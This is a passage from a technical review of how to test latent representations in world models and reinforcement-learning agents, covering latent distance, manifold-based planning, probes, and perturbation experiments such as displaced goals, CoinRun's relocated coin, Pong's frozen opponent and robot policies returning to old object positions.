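The reversal is small, less than 4% from the peak, but it coincides with planning failures. With goals 100 steps away, the planner failed in 37 of 50 episodes, and in 26 of those the agent finished further from the goal than it started. Singh then replaced latent distance with the distance between decoded positions, leaving the encoder and predictor unchanged. Success rose from 26% to 88%, and from 14% to 70% with the released weights, which shows that the representation already contained the position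 but Euclidean distance in latent space was a poor measure of how far apart positions were.

Four checkpoints fell in the same order by rank correlation (.87, .85, .45 and .42) as by success on distant goals (80%, 66%, 26% and 14%). This agrees with the SCALE result on Two-Room. But each checkpoint came from a single training run, and other training settings differed between them, so the match does not establish a cause.

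### Distance along the latent manifold

An average over pairs also hides how uneven latent distance can be around a single goal. *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (You, Tao and colleagues, 2026) computed LeWM's planning cost with the Two-Room agent placed at every feasible point of a fine grid. For one goal, the cost had a rank correlation of .91 with shortest-path length to the goal among positions within 12 pixels of it, but −.17 over the whole arena. Some distant regions had a much lower cost than their surroundings, and the agent became trapped in them.

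Their October study explains this by proposing that the vectors lie near a low-dimensional curved surface, or manifold. Straight-line distance is accurate over short stretches, but because the surface bends, two scenes far apart along it may be fairly close in a straight line. To estimate distance along the surface, the researchers encoded 5,000 training images, linked two vectors if each was among the other's 15 nearest neighbours, and measured the shortest route through the links.

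Using this distance for planning, without retraining the model, raised success on the most distant goals in all four of LeWM's tasks:

| Task | Straight-line distance | Distance through the graph |
|---|---|---|
| Two-Room | 27.3% | 94.6% |
| Reacher | 80.6% | 100% |
| Cube | 34.8% | 50.6% |
| Push-T | 12.8% | 27.9% |

Two controls support the explanation. The first kept the same 5,000 points but used straight-line distances between them. Two-Room success reached only 41.3%, and Cube and Push-T did slightly worse than with ordinary latent distance. The second replaced the learned predictor with the real simulator on Two-Room, Cube and Push-T. The graph kept its advantage in eight of nine settings, so it was not merely compensating for bad predictions.

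Every link in the graph is a short latent distance. If short distances contained no information about the state, adding them up could not produce a useful ordering. The improvement on Reacher and Cube is indirect evidence that Bhosikar and colleagues' account extends beyond Push-T. A direct measurement by You and colleagues also supports this. On all four tasks, they found that the median squared latent distance rises with physical distance over a short range and then flattens. But the large gains also support Hu and colleagues' practical complaint that ordinary latent distance is a poor guide to distant goals.

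Cube and Push-T remain far from solved, even when the simulator makes the predictions. The researchers suspect that contact is the reason. A gripper holding a cube looks nearly identical to one a few millimetres away, but the same action has very different effects in the two states. If the encoder places those states together, no distance built from near neighbours will separate them.

For PointMaze, the closest evidence comes from Ren and colleagues, who trained models with LeWM's regulariser but a different image network. In a simple maze, the rank correlation with path length was .38 over all pairs and .77 among pairs at most one maze cell apart. In a larger maze, the figures were .64 and .89. The relationship was again strong locally and weaker globally.

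### Factors that lose their latent coordinates

Saturation assumes that the encoder represents the coordinate in the first place. Ren and colleagues' November study analyses when it won't. They consider a factor that changes by

sₜ₊₁ = φ·sₜ + κ·aₜ + noise

where a is the action and φ, the persistence, measures how much of the factor carries over to the next step. Let δ be the share of the factor's variance that its current value and the action together leave unexplained. Suppose a linear encoder has only one latent number and it already holds factor i. With SVReg, the regulariser that only requires a minimum variance, a trace of factor j grows during training if

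δᵢ − δⱼ − (φᵢ − φⱼ)² > 0

In an invented example, the arm has φ = 0.8 and δ = 0.05, where δ is low because actions explain much of the arm's movement. The block has φ = 0.95, and actions explain none of its movement, so δ = 1 − 0.95² = 0.0975. If the latent number encodes the arm, the expression for the block is −0.07, and the latent number cannot start to encode the block. If it encodes the block, the expression for the arm is +0.025, and the arm starts to replace the block.

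Many models use a stop-gradient, which treats the target vector as fixed during each training update. The condition then becomes φᵢ(φⱼ − φᵢ) > 0, which favours the more persistent factor, here the block. Real encoders are nonlinear and have many dimensions, so the analysis shows which factor training favours but does not predict what a particular model will learn.

A distance correlation can miss such a loss. On Push-T, the SVReg encoders had an average rank correlation of 0.67, but linear probes for a resting block had an average R² of −0.27. The physical distance in that correlation includes the agent's position, which the encoders represented well (0.97), and the agent tends to stay near the block. Both facts could keep the correlation high even if the encoders represented the block poorly.

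Some encoders also planned well despite a low correlation. On Cube, the encoder with LeWM's regulariser had the lowest correlation, .29, but 87.4% planning success, while SVReg had a correlation of .76 and 76.9% success. In the mazes and on Reacher, success was more closely related to the smoothness of latent paths than to the global correlation. One encoder solved 95.8% of hard goals in the simple maze with a correlation of only .15. This makes sense for a planner that replans every few steps and so depends mainly on comparisons between nearby states.

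Probe scores also need careful interpretation. With LeWM's regulariser, Ren and colleagues' probe scored −0.92 for a resting block on Push-T, whereas Hu and colleagues' linear probes scored about 0.96 for the block's position in LeWM itself. The two studies used different image networks and scenes. Ren and colleagues used only frames in which the block was still and the agent was at least 60 pixels away, fitting the probe on 15 episodes and scoring it on six others. Because a still block has the same pose in every frame, thousands of frames may contain only a few dozen distinct examples. A shortage of examples can't fully explain the low score, because the same procedure gave 0.79 for their improved encoder. An experimenter should nevertheless count distinct values of the coordinate rather than frames, and keep whole episodes out of the fitting data.

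### Reading the three results together

The table applies to one coordinate at a time. A shift is "large" if a typical change in the coordinate, such as one standard deviation, moves the representation by a substantial fraction of the distance between unrelated scenes. The distance correlation uses random pairs and the whole state, so it is the least specific of the three tests.

| Probe | Correlation | Latent shift | Likely explanation | Useful next check |
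|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | High | Large | The representation contains the coordinate, is sensitive to it, and orders scenes well overall | Repeat the correlation with the other coordinates matched |
| Accurate | Low | Large | Latent distance saturates, as for LeWM's block position on Push-T, or other content adds to it | Split the correlation by physical distance |
| Accurate | High | Small | Other coordinates account for most of the distance, or the probe recovers this one through a correlated coordinate | Test the probe on scenes where the two vary independently |
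| Accurate | Low | Small | The coordinate has low metric leverage, as in the 12-dimensional example, or the probe recovers it through a correlated coordinate | Measure how much variance the probe's directions have |
| Poor | High | Large | The encoder mixes the coordinate with others or represents it nonlinearly | Train a stronger probe and measure joint shifts |
| Poor | Low | Large | The encoder mixes or curves the coordinate, or the perturbed scenes are off-distribution | Run the zero-change control and train a stronger probe |
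| Poor | High | Small | The encoder has probably lost the coordinate while keeping others | Repeat the probe and the perturbation on encoders from other training seeds |
| Poor | Low | Small | The encoder has probably lost the coordinate, and its distances order the rest of the state badly too | Check that the change is visible in the image |

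## Testing whether behaviour depends on the same coordinates

A probe, a distance correlation and a latent shift describe the representation, but a policy can still ignore a large shift or amplify a small one, as in the example of the invented encoder with three outputs. To find out which coordinates the agent relies on, the experimenter repeats the perturbation and measures what the agent does.

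### From latent shift to action

Suppose a policy computes its action as a weighted sum of the representation's entries, a = w·φ(s). If a perturbation shifts the representation by the vector Δφ, the action changes by Δa = w·Δφ. With weights w = (0, 100), two perturbations have very different effects:

- Moving the block gives Δφ = (4, 0), a latent shift of 4.
  The action changes by 0·4 + 100·0 = 0.
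- Moving a lamp gives Δφ = (0, 0.02), a latent shift of 0.02.
  The action changes by 0·0 + 100·0.02 = 2.

The encoder is 200 times as sensitive to the block's movement as to the lamp's, but the agent relies only on the lamp. A shift in the representation changes the agent's behaviour only through the part that lies along w. For small shifts, the same is true of a nonlinear policy, with its local derivatives in place of w.

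A change of exactly zero is the only latent result that also holds for behaviour. If a perturbation leaves the latent vector unchanged, a policy with no other input can't respond to it. But many robot policies also receive joint angles or earlier frames, so the experimenter has to check for other inputs.

LeWM's planner has no trained weights, but a large shift in the goal vector can also leave its choice of plan unchanged. Suppose moving an object in the goal image shifts the goal vector by Δ, and let ẑ₁ and ẑ₂ be the predicted outcomes of two plans. The difference between the plans' squared distances to the goal then changes by −2Δ·(ẑ₁ − ẑ₂). If none of the candidate plans moves that object, their predicted outcomes may hardly differ along Δ, so the planner may choose the same plan even when Δ is large.

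### What to measure

The most direct measure is how much the next action changes. For continuous actions, the experimenter can divide ‖a′ − a‖ by the typical size of an action, where a and a′ are the actions before and after the perturbation. For a choice among buttons, the experimenter can compare the probability of each button before and after. Some policies generate actions from random noise, so both runs should start from the same noise to keep chance from contributing to the difference.

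Many agents also estimate the value of a state, meaning the reward they can expect from it. This estimate is easy to record, but it may depend on different coordinates than the actions do.

Running the whole episode shows whether the dependence matters for the task. Small changes in action can add up over many steps, or the agent can correct them in response to later observations. The outcome is harder to interpret because it also depends on the agent's skill. Experiments on reward shaping with actionable representations and planning with SCALE also measured outcomes, but they compared whole encoders, not single coordinates.

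### Moving the goal in a planner

When a planner works towards a goal image, the experimenter can move one object in that image and change nothing else. Bhosikar and colleagues did this in *Spoofing the Latent State* for LeWM's four tasks, with 300 episodes on Push-T and 250 on each of the others. They ran the same episodes and random seeds with the true goal and the altered one, and always scored success against the true goal.

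| Task | Change in the goal image | Success, true goal | Success, displaced goal | Episodes that met the true goal at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | Block moved 17.5 pixels | 87.0% | 18.3% | 0.3% |
| Two-Room | Agent moved 32 pixels | 86.0% | 38.4% | 8.4% |
| Reacher | Arm turned 0.4 radians | 61.2% | 17.6% | 0.4% |
| Cube | Cube moved 8 cm | 70.0% | 55.6% | 73.2% |

Redrawing the true Push-T goal left success at 85.3%, so the drawing process can't explain the fall to 18.3%. The planner also depends on the block's position in the live camera images. Success was 27.0% when the live images showed the block displaced and the goal image was correct.

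Cube looks like an exception because in 183 of its 250 episodes the cube started within 4 cm of its goal. In the other 67, the planner succeeded 38.8% of the time with the true goal and 26.9% with the displaced one. That is a difference of eight episodes, too few for a firm conclusion.

The 183 episodes are more informative. Success there fell from 81.4% to 66.1%, so the displaced goal affected the planner's behaviour. But a planner that relied on the cube's position and could move the cube reliably would have pushed it 8 cm away and failed nearly every time. Either this planner gave the cube's position little weight or it couldn't move the cube reliably, and the low success rate on the other 67 episodes suggests that poor control was at least part of the reason. An encoder can therefore be highly sensitive to the cube's position, as LeWM's is, while the success rate changes only modestly.

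Arrival at the displaced goal is stronger evidence of reliance than failure at the true goal. Anything that disrupts planning causes failure, but arrival at the displaced goal is much harder to explain unless the planner was following the object. On Reacher, the misplaced floor pattern roughly halved success even though the goal image showed the arm in the right pose. For the clean displaced goals in the table, the paper reports only the success rate at the true goal.

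A simple way to measure following is to run each episode with both goals and compute

following = (u·(x_displaced − x_true)) / d

where x_displaced and x_true are the object's final positions under the two goals, d is the distance by which the experimenter moved the goal, and u is a vector of length 1 in that direction. If the goal moves 17.5 pixels to the right and the block ends 14 pixels further right, the score is 0.8. A planner that ignores the change scores 0, and one that fails in random directions averages about 0.

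Push-T gives some indirect evidence that behaviour follows the displaced goal. Success at the true goal was 18.3% when the displaced goal was 17.5 pixels away and 7.7% when it was 35 pixels away. If the block tends to stop a little short of the displaced goal, it will sometimes be within 8.8 pixels of the true goal at the smaller displacement, but rarely at the larger one.

### The relocated coin

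The best-known example of moving an object to expose a wrong dependence comes from CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent is rewarded only for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When they then placed the coin at random, the agents still avoided enemies and obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

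The researchers also measured the value estimate on 950 images, with and without a visible coin. The estimate was much higher near the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference. They then made the end wall permeable. The value estimate was highest just before the wall, yet the agent passed through it in all 114 cases. The agent's actions depended on something closer to "keep moving right", but someone who had measured only values would have concluded that it was heading for the wall.

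Placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that varying the coin's position within the rightmost 20% of the level during training was enough for the agent to collect it anywhere.

Success rates can easily mislead in this game because an agent running to the right often hits the coin by accident. In the later *CoinRun* (2023), an ordinary agent collected the relocated coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. A method designed to recover the intended goal reached 65.42%, nearly tripling the ordinary agent's margin over the baseline. Langosco and colleagues had made a similar comparison with an invisible coin. Their agent missed the real coin less often than that baseline implied, so it is slightly too strong to say that the agent ignores the coin.

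*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) examined such an agent and found that its internal state doesn't appear to represent the coin. If so, no policy using that representation could have followed the coin, and a latent-shift test should have revealed the fault without running an episode. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compared ways of choosing training levels in grid worlds. Methods that favour levels where the agent's reward falls furthest below the best achievable were more robust to this failure than random selection, though not perfect.

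### The opponent's paddle

In Atari Pong, the computer opponent's paddle follows the ball up and down, so the paddle's height is a good guide to the ball's height, and agents learn to use it. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, test for this by overwriting the game's memory so that the opponent stands still whenever the ball is travelling towards the agent.

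They argue that a test of this kind should make the game easier or leave its difficulty unchanged. If an agent does worse in a harder game, the difficulty may be the cause. A motionless opponent doesn't make the ball harder to return, so a large drop in score suggests that the agent depends on the opponent. They tested 128 people on 15 games and their variations to check the assumption about difficulty.

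*Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues, 2025) compares Pong agents that receive different inputs. Scores range from −21, when the agent loses every point, to 21. Every agent scored 21 in the ordinary game. When the opponent stood still, an agent that received ordinary greyscale images scored −4.38, while one that received images with everything except the objects masked out scored 20.

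One agent received a list of object properties, including positions, instead of an image. It scored −21 with the motionless opponent and −20.88 with the opponent hidden. Missing information can't explain the failure, because the input included the ball's position. The agent may still have used the ball's position, but not well enough to win points once the opponent stopped moving with the ball.

### Robots that return to the old place

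Jiang and colleagues found that robot policies could encode a newly requested target and still go to the old one, but they changed the instruction, not an object's position. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) swapped the positions of the requested object and another object in the scene, kept the instruction the same, and recorded where the gripper first closed. That location is better evidence than task success because it shows where the arm went on failed attempts.

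Five of the six policies closed the gripper almost only where the object had been in training. The sixth, π0.5, reached the moved object in 42 of 200 episodes and usually returned to the old place in the rest. The researchers also kept the scene fixed and asked for a different object, which showed that the cause of the return differed between policies. Three policies went where the scene's original task would have taken them. The other three, all π models, mostly went where the newly requested object had been in training.

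In π0.5, attention, the mechanism by which the model draws information from one part of its input into another, did follow the moved object. After the move, attention from the object's name to the object's part of the image was 6.4 times the image average. Attention is different from a latent shift, but in both cases a change can register inside the model without affecting its behaviour.

To test whether this information affected the arm, the researchers blocked two routes separately. They used a stricter count because in two of the five tasks the moved object sat where another task's object had been in training. By this count, the unaltered policy reached the moved object in 29 of 200 episodes. That number fell to 0 when the researchers blocked the instruction from reaching the image-processing part, and rose to 64 when they instead blocked it from reaching the action-producing part directly.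 π0.5 was therefore using the object's new position, but the direct route from instruction to action usually overrode it.

With every object in its training position, π0.5 still reached the object in 199 of 200 episodes after the direct route was cut. Both routes lead to the same place in those scenes, and they lead to different places only when the object is moved. A method that strengthens the direct route and suppresses the other raised success on the moved-object test from 16.6% to 40.8% without retraining.

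*RageVLA* (2026) describes a policy that receives a list of objects and their positions. Editing those positions changes the policy's behaviour even in the original layouts. Its performance also falls far more slowly than π0.5's as the objects move further from their original positions.

### Partners in a team

In a team, an agent's useful coordinates include its partners' positions. In *State-Space Perturbation to Assess Multi-Agent Coordination*, Zaroukian, Fernandez and Asher (2024) study three predators chasing one prey around a square arena 2 units wide. They change one partner's relative position in a single predator's observation, then compute the action that predator's network would choose. The partner doesn't actually move, so no other agent reacts and the comparison isolates that predator's response.

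For each predator and time step, they make 30 such changes: two partners, five sizes and three directions (horizontal, vertical or both). They take the sizes from the distances between agents in normal play and discard any change that would put the partner outside the arena. They then convert the action to a velocity v′, and compare it with the original velocity v:

percentage change = 100·(v − v′)/v

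Plotting the typical change against the size of the perturbation gives a "coordination profile" for each pair of agents. The ratio of two agents' responses shows which affects the other more.

Percentage change is a poor measure here because it becomes very large when the original value is near zero. A fall of 0.1 in v is a 20% change from 0.5 but a 1,000% change from 0.01. The researchers know about this and remove extreme values before averaging. They also average the signed horizontal and vertical changes, so +50% and −50% cancel, much as opposite latent shifts do if they are averaged before their length is taken. Dividing the length of the velocity change by the agent's typical speed would avoid both problems.

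A response to a partner's position also doesn't necessarily show coordination, because a predator may move away from its partner only to avoid a collision. Conversely, two predators could surround the prey even if each responds only to the prey.

### Why a heat map is not enough

Before experiments like these became common, researchers often explained an agent's behaviour with saliency maps, such as the heat maps of Breakout. Atrey and colleagues collected 46 claims based on such maps from 11 papers about game-playing agents. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of what the agent had learned, but only three had further experimental evidence. Some could not be tested, such as the claim that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

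In their own test on Amidar, a maze game, the maps highlighted the displayed score about as strongly as the player's character. The researchers changed the display in four ways, for example by fixing it at one number or resetting it to zero every few steps. The agent's reward fell by an amount that depended on the change, but the highlighting stayed much the same. Correlations between the change in reward and the change in highlighting were only 0.04 to 0.27. In another test, enemies near the player seemed to stand out more in the maps, but moving them closer or further away had almost no effect on the highlighting.

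Perturbing the game and measuring behaviour largely answers this criticism. If an agent uses the score, changing the score should change its behaviour, so the experiment can prove the claim wrong. But a change in behaviour shows only that the agent depends on the score, not how it uses it. Atrey and colleagues had suggested that the agent might associate a rising score with reward, or might use the score to look up its place in a memorised route. Lower reward is compatible with both, so distinguishing them takes a more specific perturbation, such as showing the score from a later point in the route and checking whether the agent makes the moves that belong there.

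The experimenter also has to think of a coordinate before perturbing it. Here, a saliency map gave a useful reason to suspect that the score display mattered.

### Over-specific and under-specific representations

Once a moved object has exposed a failure, the experimenter still needs to know whether to repair the encoder or the policy. Hüyük, Koblitz and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Recognition and Decision Regrets in Image-Based Reinforcement Learning*, divide the lost reward between the two. Let V(φ, π) be the expected reward with encoder φ and policy π, and V* the most that any pair could earn. For a trained pair φ₀ and π₀,

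recognition regret = V* − max_π V(φ₀, π)

decision regret = max_π V(φ₀, π) − V(φ₀, π₀)

Recognition regret is what even the best policy would lose by having to use this encoder. Decision regret is what the actual policy loses in addition. To estimate them in new scenes, the researchers freeze the encoder and retrain the policy there, then compare the result with that of retraining both the encoder and the policy.

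A representation is under-specific if it leaves out something the task needs, which results in high recognition regret. The CoinRun agent whose internal state lacked the coin has this problem. A representation is over-specific if it keeps what the task needs but also keeps irrelevant detail that misleads the policy, which results in high decision regret. The policy that responded to the lamp has this problem, since the block's position was available to it.

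The researchers used a version of Pong that always played out identically and showed a frame counter on the screen, so an agent could win by memorising what to do at each count. They then changed the starting position without changing the counter. On a scale where the maximum regret is about 1, an agent that saw the whole screen had a regret of 0.655, of which 0.652 was decision regret. Its encoder had kept enough information to play well, but its policy had come to rely on the counter. An agent that saw only the counter had a regret of 0.954, of which 0.737 was recognition regret.

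Shrinking the representation doesn't necessarily reduce total regret. In a maze where a door's colour indicated its position during training, the researchers gradually reduced the encoder's output from 64 channels. Decision regret fell, but recognition regret rose because the encoder kept the colour and dropped information the agent needed, and the total did not improve.

### Irrelevant changes and learned actions

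Sensitivity to irrelevant coordinates can also do harm before anyone trains a policy. A latent action model learns from videos without recorded robot actions. It compresses the change between two frames into a short vector, the latent action, and uses that vector to predict the second frame from the first. Robot policies can then train on latent actions instead of real ones.

In *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It*, Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026) split the scene, much as Luo and colleagues did, into a relevant part s and an irrelevant part ξ. The noise that ξ adds to the difference between two encoded frames has average squared size

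P(ξ changes) · E[ ‖φ(s, ξ′) − φ(s, ξ)‖² ]

where the average covers the cases in which ξ does change. The second factor is the squared latent shift for an irrelevant perturbation. If the background changes in 20% of frame pairs and the squared shift averages 5, the noise is 1. Halving every shift would reduce it to 0.25.

In a simulated linear model, the researchers strengthened the background's effect on the observations and trained a probe to recover the true action from the latent action. The probe's error rose with both the strength of this effect and how often the background changed. The experiment doesn't perfectly isolate sensitivity, because in this model the background also alters how each action appears in the observation.

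They found a related fault in LAPA, an existing latent action model, using pairs of robot videos that showed the same movement by different-looking arms. They inferred a latent action from the first frame of one video and the second frame of the other, then had the model predict what followed the first frame. The arm in the prediction looked like the one in the other video, so the latent action had encoded the arm's appearance as well as its movement.

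Two changes to training made the latent actions more consistent across backgrounds. One uses a latent action inferred against one background to predict the next frame against another. The other trains the model to predict recorded actions, or another target that the background barely affects. Both also improved control in simulated tasks with distracting backgrounds. This is evidence that sensitivity to irrelevant coordinates affects behaviour, although the changes may also have improved the latent actions in other ways.
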